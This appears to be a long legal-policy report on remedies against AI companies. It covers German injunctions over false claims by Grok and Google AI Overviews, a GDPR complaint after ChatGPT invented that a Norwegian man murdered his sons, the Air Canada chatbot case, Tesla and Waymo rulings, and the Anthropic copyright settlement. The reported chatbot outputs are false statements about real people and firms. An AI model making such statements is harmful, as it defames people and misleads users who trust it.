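German courts do not require proof of fault or financial loss before ordering a company to stop making a false statement, so a plaintiff there avoids two of the reasons Walters lost. Campact, a German campaign group, sought such an order after Grok told a user on X in August 2025 that a large share of the group's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. Hamburg's regional court granted an interim order against xAI 48 days after the post (LG Hamburg, 2025).

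Campact also benefited from the burden of proof, because xAI had to show that the statement was true and made no submission. The court held that using an AI to write the post made no difference. Grok presented its answers as based on facts, so users would believe them, and xAI had adopted the statement by publishing it on Grok's account. Each breach can cost xAI up to €250,000, but the money would go to the state, and Campact received no compensation.

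The order's wording covers only claims made in one particular post, which xAI can delete. German courts usually extend such orders to later statements with the same core meaning, and according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, this one means that Grok may no longer make the claim. But Grok can repeat the claim privately to any user, and Campact would have to find out before it could ask for a fine.

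The Munich judgment, from May 2026, is broader. Google's AI Overviews had linked two related publishing companies to subscription fraud, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement, so Google lost the legal protection that search engines have for other people's pages. The court banned eight claims about one of the companies, including that it lured customers into subscription traps, with the same maximum fine for each breach. Google plans to appeal, as Connor reports for the broadcaster DW.

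The publishers complained on February 2, and a similar false text was still appearing on February 10. By the time of the judgment, Google's Overviews had changed and expressly told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. A developer can therefore make a useful correction when its system summarises current web pages. Given the timing, the complaint is a likely cause of the change, though Google attributed it to a machine-learning update.

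### The Holmen complaint

European data protection law offers individuals another way to seek a correction. In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which could make the story convincing to a neighbour.

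The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf in March 2025. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people rights to correction and erasure. Holmen does not have to prove that anyone else read the answer, that OpenAI was careless, or that he lost money. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust its model. The authority does not appear to have ruled yet. Companies cannot use this route, as the Munich court confirmed, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

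By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model. The case may therefore depend on whether a model's parameters can contain personal data. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that this depends on the particular model. If the parameters do contain personal data, a regulator could require OpenAI to retrain the model; otherwise, OpenAI may need to fix only ChatGPT's answers, perhaps with a filter.

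OpenAI also lets people ask it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, even if they have no account. They must explain what is wrong and prove their identity. The company decides case by case and may refuse, and a removal does not affect other chatbots.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Someone who loses money by relying on a company's own chatbot has a much easier claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline then refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after the trip.

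Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and found the airline negligent. It also said that a customer should not have to check one part of a company's website against another, even though the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

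The award covered Moffatt's whole loss and came about 15 months after his conversation with the chatbot. He had a dated record of the chatbot's answer and had acted on it, and his loss was the difference between two fares. He did not have to argue about reputation or free speech.

The award is far too small to deter an airline. If one misled traveller in 100 brings a claim, the airline pays about C$8 for each person it misled and saves about C$651 on each. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and this one did not require changes to the chatbot. Reporters found no chatbot on the airline's website that week, but Air Canada may have had other reasons for removing it. The conversation took place before the launch of ChatGPT, so the case probably did not involve a modern language model.

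A court order to stop making false claims can fill part of this gap. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had given its two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold. The judgment is not final (Eckert 2026, *Liability for AI*). A registered association brought the case, so no patient had to come forward with a loss. The clinic must stop the false claims, but the ruling does not bind the company that built the chatbot.

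## Tesla's Autopilot verdict and the power to suspend a permit

Jake Moffatt won C$650.88 because he relied on wrong information from an airline's chatbot. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami awarded about $243 million against Tesla over a driver who had relied too heavily on his car's software. More than a year later, Tesla is still fighting the award. California has used a different remedy against car companies, its control over the licences and permits they need to do business.

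### The crash and the award

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

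McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down what Tesla owes.

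| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensatory damages for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, split between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The compensatory damages cover only Tesla's share of the fault. If $42.6 million is 33 percent of the loss, the whole loss was about $129 million, and McGee was responsible for the other $86 million. Few drivers have that much money, so the plaintiffs probably recovered only a small part of it from him. The punitive damages, which Tesla alone owes, would more than cover what he didn't pay.

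### How a jury could blame both

Tesla has maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. It pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. On this view, a careless driver caused the crash, and it would have happened in any car.

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was careless but argued that Tesla's design made such carelessness more likely and more dangerous. According to Marquette Law School, their two main theories were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its checks on whether drivers were paying attention were too weak. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" led drivers to expect too much of the system.

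The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A manufacturer can therefore foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention. That makes it hard to treat McGee's behaviour as unforeseeable, and OpenAI's misuse defence has the same weakness.

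The jury could also reasonably blame both, since McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Tesla might have prevented it by making Autopilot unavailable there or by detecting his inattention sooner. The size of the punitive award is harder to explain, but the plaintiffs suggested at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, and jurors who believed this may have wanted to punish the company.

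### Has anyone been paid?

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the award, order a new trial or at least reduce the award. It argued that the jury should not have heard about unrelated crashes, and that a reckless driver's crash did not show that Tesla had recklessly disregarded life (CarComplaints, *Benavides v. Tesla*). Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

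The case is now before a federal appeals court. In July, the attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict, or else limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as they say Florida law requires. They argue in their brief that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

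The effect of such a limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's own $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would cut the total to about $170 million. Three times the whole $129 million loss is $387 million, so the $200 million in punitive damages would stand.

The argument about innovation is weaker because the plaintiffs did not object to driver assistance itself. A company can limit where driver assistance works and check that the driver is watching while keeping most of the benefits, and the jury heard evidence about both measures.

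As of early December 2026, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled, and there is no sign that Tesla has paid. A defendant can usually postpone payment during an appeal by posting a bond, which guarantees the money if the appeal fails. More than seven years after the crash, the only money the plaintiffs are known to have received is an undisclosed sum from the settlement with McGee.

Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, which would have paid them sooner. If Tesla had known that a loss would cost $243 million, refusing would have saved it money on average only if its chance of losing was below about 25 percent, ignoring legal fees. But Tesla may have expected a much smaller award.

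### What the verdict changed

The verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits more than how it designs its cars. In September 2025, weeks after the verdict, Tesla settled two suits over fatal crashes in California on confidential terms. It had already settled a well-known case on the eve of trial in 2024, so the verdict did not start the practice, but it probably made settling more expensive. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) describes a growing wave of suits over the company's driver-assistance technology, and those plaintiffs can now point to a jury that blamed Tesla even though the driver had admitted fault.

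There is less evidence that the verdict made Tesla's cars safer. Tesla's best-known change to driver monitoring, a recall of about 2 million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers, came in December 2023, before the trial and under pressure from the federal road safety agency. In December 2025, four months after the verdict, Elon Musk wrote on X that a new version of Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, would let drivers text at the wheel, depending on the traffic. His statement suggests that the verdict had not made Tesla more cautious about drivers using phones.

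The $243 million award is large compared with others in this field. It equals about 6 percent of Tesla's 2025 profit of about $3.8 billion, a far heavier burden than the Los Angeles social media verdict placed on Meta. Tesla could absorb one such award a year, but 16 in a year would wipe out its profit, and it cannot rule that out given the number of pending suits.

Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that damages should equal the loss divided by the chance of having to pay, gives a rough way to judge the size of the award. Tesla's total bill is 5.7 times its share of the loss, which is the right amount under the rule if Tesla has to pay in about 18 percent of the cases in which it is at fault. If the appeals court cuts the total to $170 million, that percentage rises to 25. Nobody knows the true percentage, but secret settlements and the cost of a four-year lawsuit make it plausible that many injured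 people get much less than their loss.

Lawmakers may also weaken the signal. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and restricted punitive damages against them. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. Europe, by contrast, is expanding liability with new product rules that expressly cover software.

### California's case over the name "Autopilot"

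The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its licensing powers to pursue one of the plaintiffs' complaints, which was about the name "Autopilot". Carmakers need a state licence to manufacture vehicles and another to sell them, and the DMV can suspend both if a company misleads buyers.

From May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". None of the cars could drive themselves. The DMV filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences in November 2023, and Tesla then renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed in November to suspend both licences for 30 days.

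On December 16, 2025, the California DMV agreed that Tesla had broken the law but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently put the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence on hold and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. On February 17, 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would avoid any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

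Tesla sells roughly 15,000 new cars a month in California, so at $40,000 each, a 30-day suspension would have delayed about $600 million of sales. Tesla's loss would have been smaller, because many buyers would have waited and only part of that revenue is profit. Still, Tesla could avoid the whole loss by changing a word, and a company in that position will nearly always do so.

It is less certain that the DMV caused everything that followed. In January 2026, Tesla dropped Autopilot throughout the United States (Electrek, 2026), although the DMV's authority ends at the state border. One explanation is that Tesla has a single national website, which is easier to change for everyone. Another is revenue, since buyers who want the car to steer itself now have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving. The deadline probably determined the timing, and the subscriptions may explain why Tesla went further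 than it had to.

The DMV's case did not compensate people who had bought a car because of the advertisements, or anyone those buyers had hurt. The decision came more than four and a half years after the first of the advertisements at issue. Renaming the system also does not necessarily make distracted drivers pay attention to the road.

### Waymo and the closed freeway

The DMV can act much faster against cars that actually drive themselves, because a company needs its permission to put them on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of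 it to slow it down.

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

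The company says that nobody was hurt and no car crashed. No victim received any money, but the DMV did not need a victim to issue its order. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson justified the order by citing the danger to construction workers, vehicles and equipment in these zones.

The November order was a second attempt to keep Waymo cars out of construction zones. In May 2026, the cars had driven into construction zones on freeways, and one passenger wrote online that he had "felt utterly helpless" as his car went through the cones. Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide, filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and updated its software. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars would be back within days. About three months later, they were driving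 into construction zones again.

So the first pause changed Waymo's conduct immediately but didn't fix the problem. This time, before its cars can return to freeways, the company has to show the DMV that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department has set no date. Waymo loses freeway business while its software falls short, so it has a strong reason to do the work properly.

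### The cost of stopping a safer car

Unlike most bans on dangerous products, a ban on Waymo's cars might not make people safer, because the people who would have ridden in them may travel with human drivers instead.

Waymo's own comparison covers the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that they were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The injury crash rates were 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, so each million miles that shifted from Waymo to ordinary drivers would add about three injury crashes.

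An independent IIHS study found similar results. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower overall, 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small.

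These numbers are of little use for judging safety on freeways. Waymo's human comparison excludes them, and so did the period that the IIHS studied, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from past miles may be a poor guide to the cars on the road today.

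A car that is safer than a human driver on almost every trip may still be unsafe to send towards a road crew at night, so the scope of the order matters more than Waymo's overall record. The DMV stopped the cars on the roads where they had repeatedly failed and left them on city streets, where the safety evidence is strong and they give more than half a million rides a week. Suspending the whole permit would have been much harder to defend, since it would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

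### Why a permit works faster than a lawsuit

| | Tesla verdict | Tesla's marketing | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Crash, April 2019 | Advertisements from May 2021 | Closure entered on November 5, 2026 |
| Decision | August 2025 | December 2025 | November 11, 2026 |
| Time between them | Over 6 years | Over 4½ years | 6 days |
| Money for victims | $243 million, under appeal | None | None |
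| What the company did | Settled other suits | Dropped the word "Autopilot" | Stopped driverless freeway rides |

The six days make the DMV look a little faster than it was, because it had known about the construction zones since May. But most of the difference comes from who has to prove what. Benavides's family had to prove that a defect in Autopilot helped to kill her, whereas Waymo has to prove that its cars are safe enough to return to freeways, and it earns nothing there until it does. No jury has to put a value on anyone's loss, and an appeal by Waymo would not by itself put the cars back on the road.

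The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term that its rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech. An official who fears blame for a spectacular crash, and gets no credit for the ordinary crashes that driverless cars avoid, may be too quick to use this power. Losing a permit can have serious consequences for a company. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost both of its driverless permits in 2023, and GM stopped funding the service the following year.

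California police can also cite driverless cars for traffic violations under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, although the record of violations might still influence it. A regulator that can restrict a company's permit can give it a reason to care about that record.

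The permit system also explains why the DMV treated Tesla differently. California requires these permits for cars that can drive themselves, but Autopilot always needed a human to supervise it. The department had no driverless permit to restrict, so it had to build a case about advertising instead. A system that tells its driver to stay alert can escape the stricter rules even if drivers do not stay alert in practice. Chatbot companies are in an even easier position because they generally need no licence to offer their product to the public, which leaves a regulator with nothing to suspend.

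## The $1.5 billion settlement over Anthropic's pirated books

Chatbot companies have no operating permit that could be revoked, but they can be sued under copyright law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit by paying $1.5 billion to the owners of books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The first payments reached authors in late November 2026, 27 months after three writers sued, which is less time than the median federal case that goes to trial takes to finish.

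### The ruling on training and piracy

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson accused Anthropic of pirating their books and training Claude on them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, treated the piracy and the training as separate questions. US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use", depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

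Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, because the model learns from them to produce something new. He also found it lawful for Anthropic to buy print books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it meant to train on them. Alsup held that fair use did not excuse this, and that Anthropic would still be liable for the theft if it later bought a copy.

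That left only the pirated library for trial. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the writers to represent a class of people who owned rights in books from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The two sides agreed on the outline of a settlement the next month.

### Why the sum was so large

Copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which US law sets at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. The class covered 482,460 works, so even a small difference in the amount per work greatly changes the total.

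| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

A jury would probably not have awarded close to the maximum for every book, but even a fifth of the maximum would have exceeded the $13 billion that Anthropic was then about to raise from investors. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* concludes that the company faced a "truly catastrophic payout" if it lost. The authors also had a reason to settle, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to reverse the class certification, and without a class most owners would have had to sue alone.

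The plaintiffs did not face most of the obstacles that stop other claims against AI companies. The copying itself was the wrong, so they did not have to prove that it had caused an injury. Section 230 did not matter because Anthropic had downloaded the files itself, and Claude's terms of service were irrelevant. The books were also easy to list because lawyers could match the pirate sites' catalogues to ISBNs and copyright registrations, whereas every conversation with a chatbot is different.

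Fixed damages would not have been enough without the class action, which was possible because one company had done the same thing to every member of the class. Congress also lets people whose intimate images are shared without their consent claim a fixed $150,000, but each of them normally has to find and sue a different person.

### The approval order

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and gave her reasons in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3 percent. The final count was 449,731, or 93 percent, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026). The median claims rate in the FTC's study of consumer settlements was 9 percent.

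The comparison is a little generous because 93 percent is a share of books, not of people. One owner's claim triggers payment for a book, and according to the Authors Guild, an author who did not file will still receive a share if the publisher did. A large publisher can claim thousands of titles at once. Even so, the result is impressive. The settlement's administrator found owners through publishers, writers' groups and copyright records, and its notices reached owners of 99.5 percent of the works. A payment of $3,000 a book also gave people more reason to file than the few dollars offered in many consumer cases.

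The judge overruled every objection. Many objectors said $3,000 per work was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. She answered that the owners could have lost at trial and received nothing. A verdict of several billion dollars would also have been risky, because courts have questioned whether such totals are constitutional when a large class claims statutory damages. Owners of only 1,802 works validly opted out by the deadline.

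The judge awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, about 6.8 percent of the fund, after they had first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, by the Authors Alliance, the award comes to about $2,953 an hour. The reduction from $187.5 million is worth about $190 for each claimed book. The three named plaintiffs received $15,000 each for their work on the case, instead of the $50,000 their lawyers had requested.

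### Who has been paid

Anthropic pays into the fund in instalments.

| Date | Amount, before interest |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, after preliminary approval | $300 million |
| July 2026, after final approval | $300 million |
| August 19, 2026 | $450 million |
| Around December 19, 2026 | $450 million still due |

The last instalment was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that came sooner. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 brought the date forward.

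The first distribution pays $2,203.56 for each claimed work, and the final instalment should bring the total to about $3,060 plus interest. A self-published author keeps all of it. For most other books, the default is an even split between author and publisher, which would leave the author about $1,530. Payments have begun to arrive, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Verge that the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers.

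The fund had about $991 million ready for the first round, but not all of it has been paid out, because payments are on hold for works whose owners disagree about the split. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement's list. Half of the first payment on all of them would be about $15.5 million, but the company announced on December 7 that it had received £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Disputes may explain much of the gap, as may books whose rights have gone back to their authors.

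The split between authors and publishers has caused more anger than the total. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* calls publishers the big winners and quotes authors who resent sharing the money with companies that didn't write the books. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the court in October that the process for disputed claims was confusing, full of software bugs and biased towards publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). Martínez-Olguín had earlier found the process reasonable, and the court has not ruled it unfair. A court-appointed special master decides any dispute that the owners cannot settle, and those decisions cannot be appealed.

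A few publishers have given up their share. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, owns about 400 of the listed works outright and could have kept all the money for them, but it is passing the money to the writers, as Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share on* (2026) reports.

Whether the payments count as full relief depends on what the authors lost. A payment of $1,530 is hundreds of times the royalty on one unsold copy of a book, but it may be far too small if the authors lost a share of Claude's value, or future readers who ask a chatbot instead of buying a book. Graeber said in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that he was proud of winning "a meaningful number", but he hesitated to call the outcome an all-out win.

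### Books outside the list

The number of listed works is only about 7 percent of the more than seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded. Some of the other copies were duplicates. To be listed, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and a U.S. copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration had to come either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

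These conditions roughly follow the rules for statutory damages, so authors could be excluded because of paperwork they had left to a publisher. One author complained on Writer Beware that a publisher had failed to register three of her books and would take half the money for the two it did register. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to widen the class, but she refused because only owners of listed works could object and the settlement left others' claims intact.

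The owners of unlisted books can therefore still sue Anthropic, but many of them cannot get statutory damages. They would have to prove a loss or a share of Anthropic's profits, which usually costs far more than one book is worth, so few of them can afford to sue.

Class members also keep some claims, because the settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about acquiring and copying the listed works before August 25, 2025. An author can still sue if Claude reproduces passages from a book, or if Anthropic pirates one again. A group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out has sued separately, and Faisal reports that in late November 2026 another group sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

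### Are the models affected?

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate sites and any copies made from them, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them, for example as evidence in other lawsuits. It does not have to delete or retrain any model. One objector asked that Anthropic delete models, a remedy the FTC has imposed in other cases, but Martínez-Olguín held that this went beyond the settlement's scope.

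Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, destroying the files could not change those models. News reports, including Fortune (2026), still often describe the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated books.

The judge quoted this statement without making a finding of her own. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released, or Books3, a third collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and that Alsup excluded from the class. Outsiders cannot easily check the statement because Anthropic does not publish its training data.

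Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could also buy a used copy of a book whose pirated file it had destroyed, scan the copy and train on the scan. The destruction clause ends Anthropic's unlawful possession of the files, but it gives authors almost no control over whether AI models are trained on their work.

### Did it change how developers get books?

Anthropic had begun to change its methods before anybody sued. According to Alsup's ruling, its staff became wary of pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024, six months before the lawsuit, the company hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source of books. It then spent many millions of dollars on print books. Fear of copyright liability apparently caused this change, which predates the settlement. Even so, the company kept its pirated library.

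The settlement has made piracy look like a bad deal for a developer deciding today. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, seven million would cost $140 million. With a possible bill of $1.5 billion, piracy saves money only if the chance of having to pay is below about 9 percent. A company in a hurry might still highly value getting seven million books within days, and $1.5 billion was less than 2 percent of the $81.3 billion in Anthropic's stock offering. But the settlement amount is public, unlike the one in the Character.AI settlement, so competitors that used the same sites can estimate what they might owe.

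It is less clear whether the settlement affects developers that obtain books lawfully, because Anthropic paid for piracy and not for training. The settlement also sets no precedent, and no appeals court will now review Alsup's reasoning in this case. Two days after his ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence. He suggested, however, that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books. If appeals courts adopt Chhabria's view, developers will often need licences even for books they have bought.

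Some developers already buy licences. In 2024, before the settlement, HarperCollins arranged for Microsoft to train on some of its non-fiction titles for $5,000 each, split equally between author and publisher. That is more than Anthropic paid per pirated book. Weeks after the Anthropic settlement, Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its competitor Suno. All three agreements included licences, and Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made with it. The record companies had sued in 2024, so the Anthropic case may have sped up these deals but was probably not the main cause.

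The settlement's clearest effect has been on plaintiffs. In January 2026 a group of music publishers sued Anthropic for about $3 billion, the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each of the more than 20,000 songs they alleged it had pirated. Plaintiffs who can show that a company used a pirate site may be able to win a large sum without winning the argument over whether training infringes copyright.

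### GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty v. Stability AI

Two European rulings from November 2025 addressed what a copyright owner can get when the dispute is about the model itself. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The regional court in Munich held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output.

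The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them, to disclose information about how it had used them, and to pay damages, with the amount still to be determined. It refused the company a grace period. The ruling was not final, and OpenAI disagreed with it.

A filter on ChatGPT's answers would not satisfy the ban on storage. If higher courts uphold that ban, OpenAI would have to license the lyrics from GEMA, find a reliable way to remove them, or stop offering the models in Germany. A licence looks like the cheapest option, and it would pay songwriters for the use of their lyrics in the models, whereas the Anthropic settlement does not pay authors for training.

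The photo agency Getty Images had much less success in London against Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models. It dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced after Stability blocked the prompts at issue, which gave Getty some of the relief it wanted without a ruling.

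On the remaining copyright claim, the judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model does not store them. Getty won only on trademark, over early versions that put its watermarks on some generated pictures, and the judge called her findings there "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty got permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

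The two courts applied different laws and considered different evidence, and GEMA could show that the model produced nearly complete lyrics. But the courts also disagreed about whether a trained model can itself be a copy, and the remedy depends heavily on that question. If a model is a copy, a court can ban its distribution as it would ban a pirated book's. If it is not, a copyright owner may have to sue in the country where the training took place, and a developer can choose to train in a country with favourable law.

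### Measuring the award by the developer's gain

A 2026 proposal would use unjust enrichment, the principle that someone who profits at another person's expense must hand over the benefit. The award would depend on the developer's gain instead of the copyright owner's loss. This is appealing because the loss from one pirated book is tiny and hard to prove, while the company that copied it may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It could also help owners who missed the registration deadline and cannot claim statutory damages.

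The gain is hard to determine. If Anthropic could lawfully have bought each listed book for $20, it saved less than $10 million by pirating them, a small fraction of even the statutory minimum. If it needed a licence for each at HarperCollins's price of $5,000, it saved about $2.4 billion. The saving therefore depends on whether the law requires a licence for training, the question that divides Alsup and Chhabria. An owner might instead ask for a share of the profits from the model, but a court would then have to work out how much of the model's value came from books and how much from other text, computing power and engineering.

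American law allows a copyright owner to claim the infringer's profits from the infringement instead of statutory damages. Owners of individual books rarely try this against AI companies, probably because it is hard to trace profits to one book among millions. A state-law claim for unjust enrichment may fail too, since federal copyright law overrides equivalent state claims. German law is more favourable to owners, who can choose to base damages on the infringer's profits or on a reasonable licence fee. This is one reason the disclosure that the Munich court ordered could matter more to GEMA than the ban.

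## Face recognition: Clearview AI's unpaid fines and Rite Aid's deletion order

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Unlike Anthropic, which could afford to pay for the books it had pirated, Clearview could not pay everyone whose photograph it had copied. It has also ignored most of the fines against it. In other face recognition cases, the FTC has tried a different remedy, requiring companies to destroy the models they built.

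Clearview's software collects photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of numbers describing its shape. A customer who uploads a picture of an unknown person gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. Lawsuits followed soon after the New York Times wrote about the company in January 2020.

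### Damages that a start-up cannot pay

The strongest claims came from Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before scanning someone's face or fingerprints, and it lets people sue over violations. A plaintiff can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees and an injunction, according to the appeals court's opinion in the class action, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026). The fixed sums are statutory damages, so plaintiffs don't have to prove a loss.

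The law has worked well against rich companies. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. Nearly 1.6 million Facebook users received about $400 each. In November 2021, months after a judge approved that settlement, Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face scans of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit was probably one cause among several.

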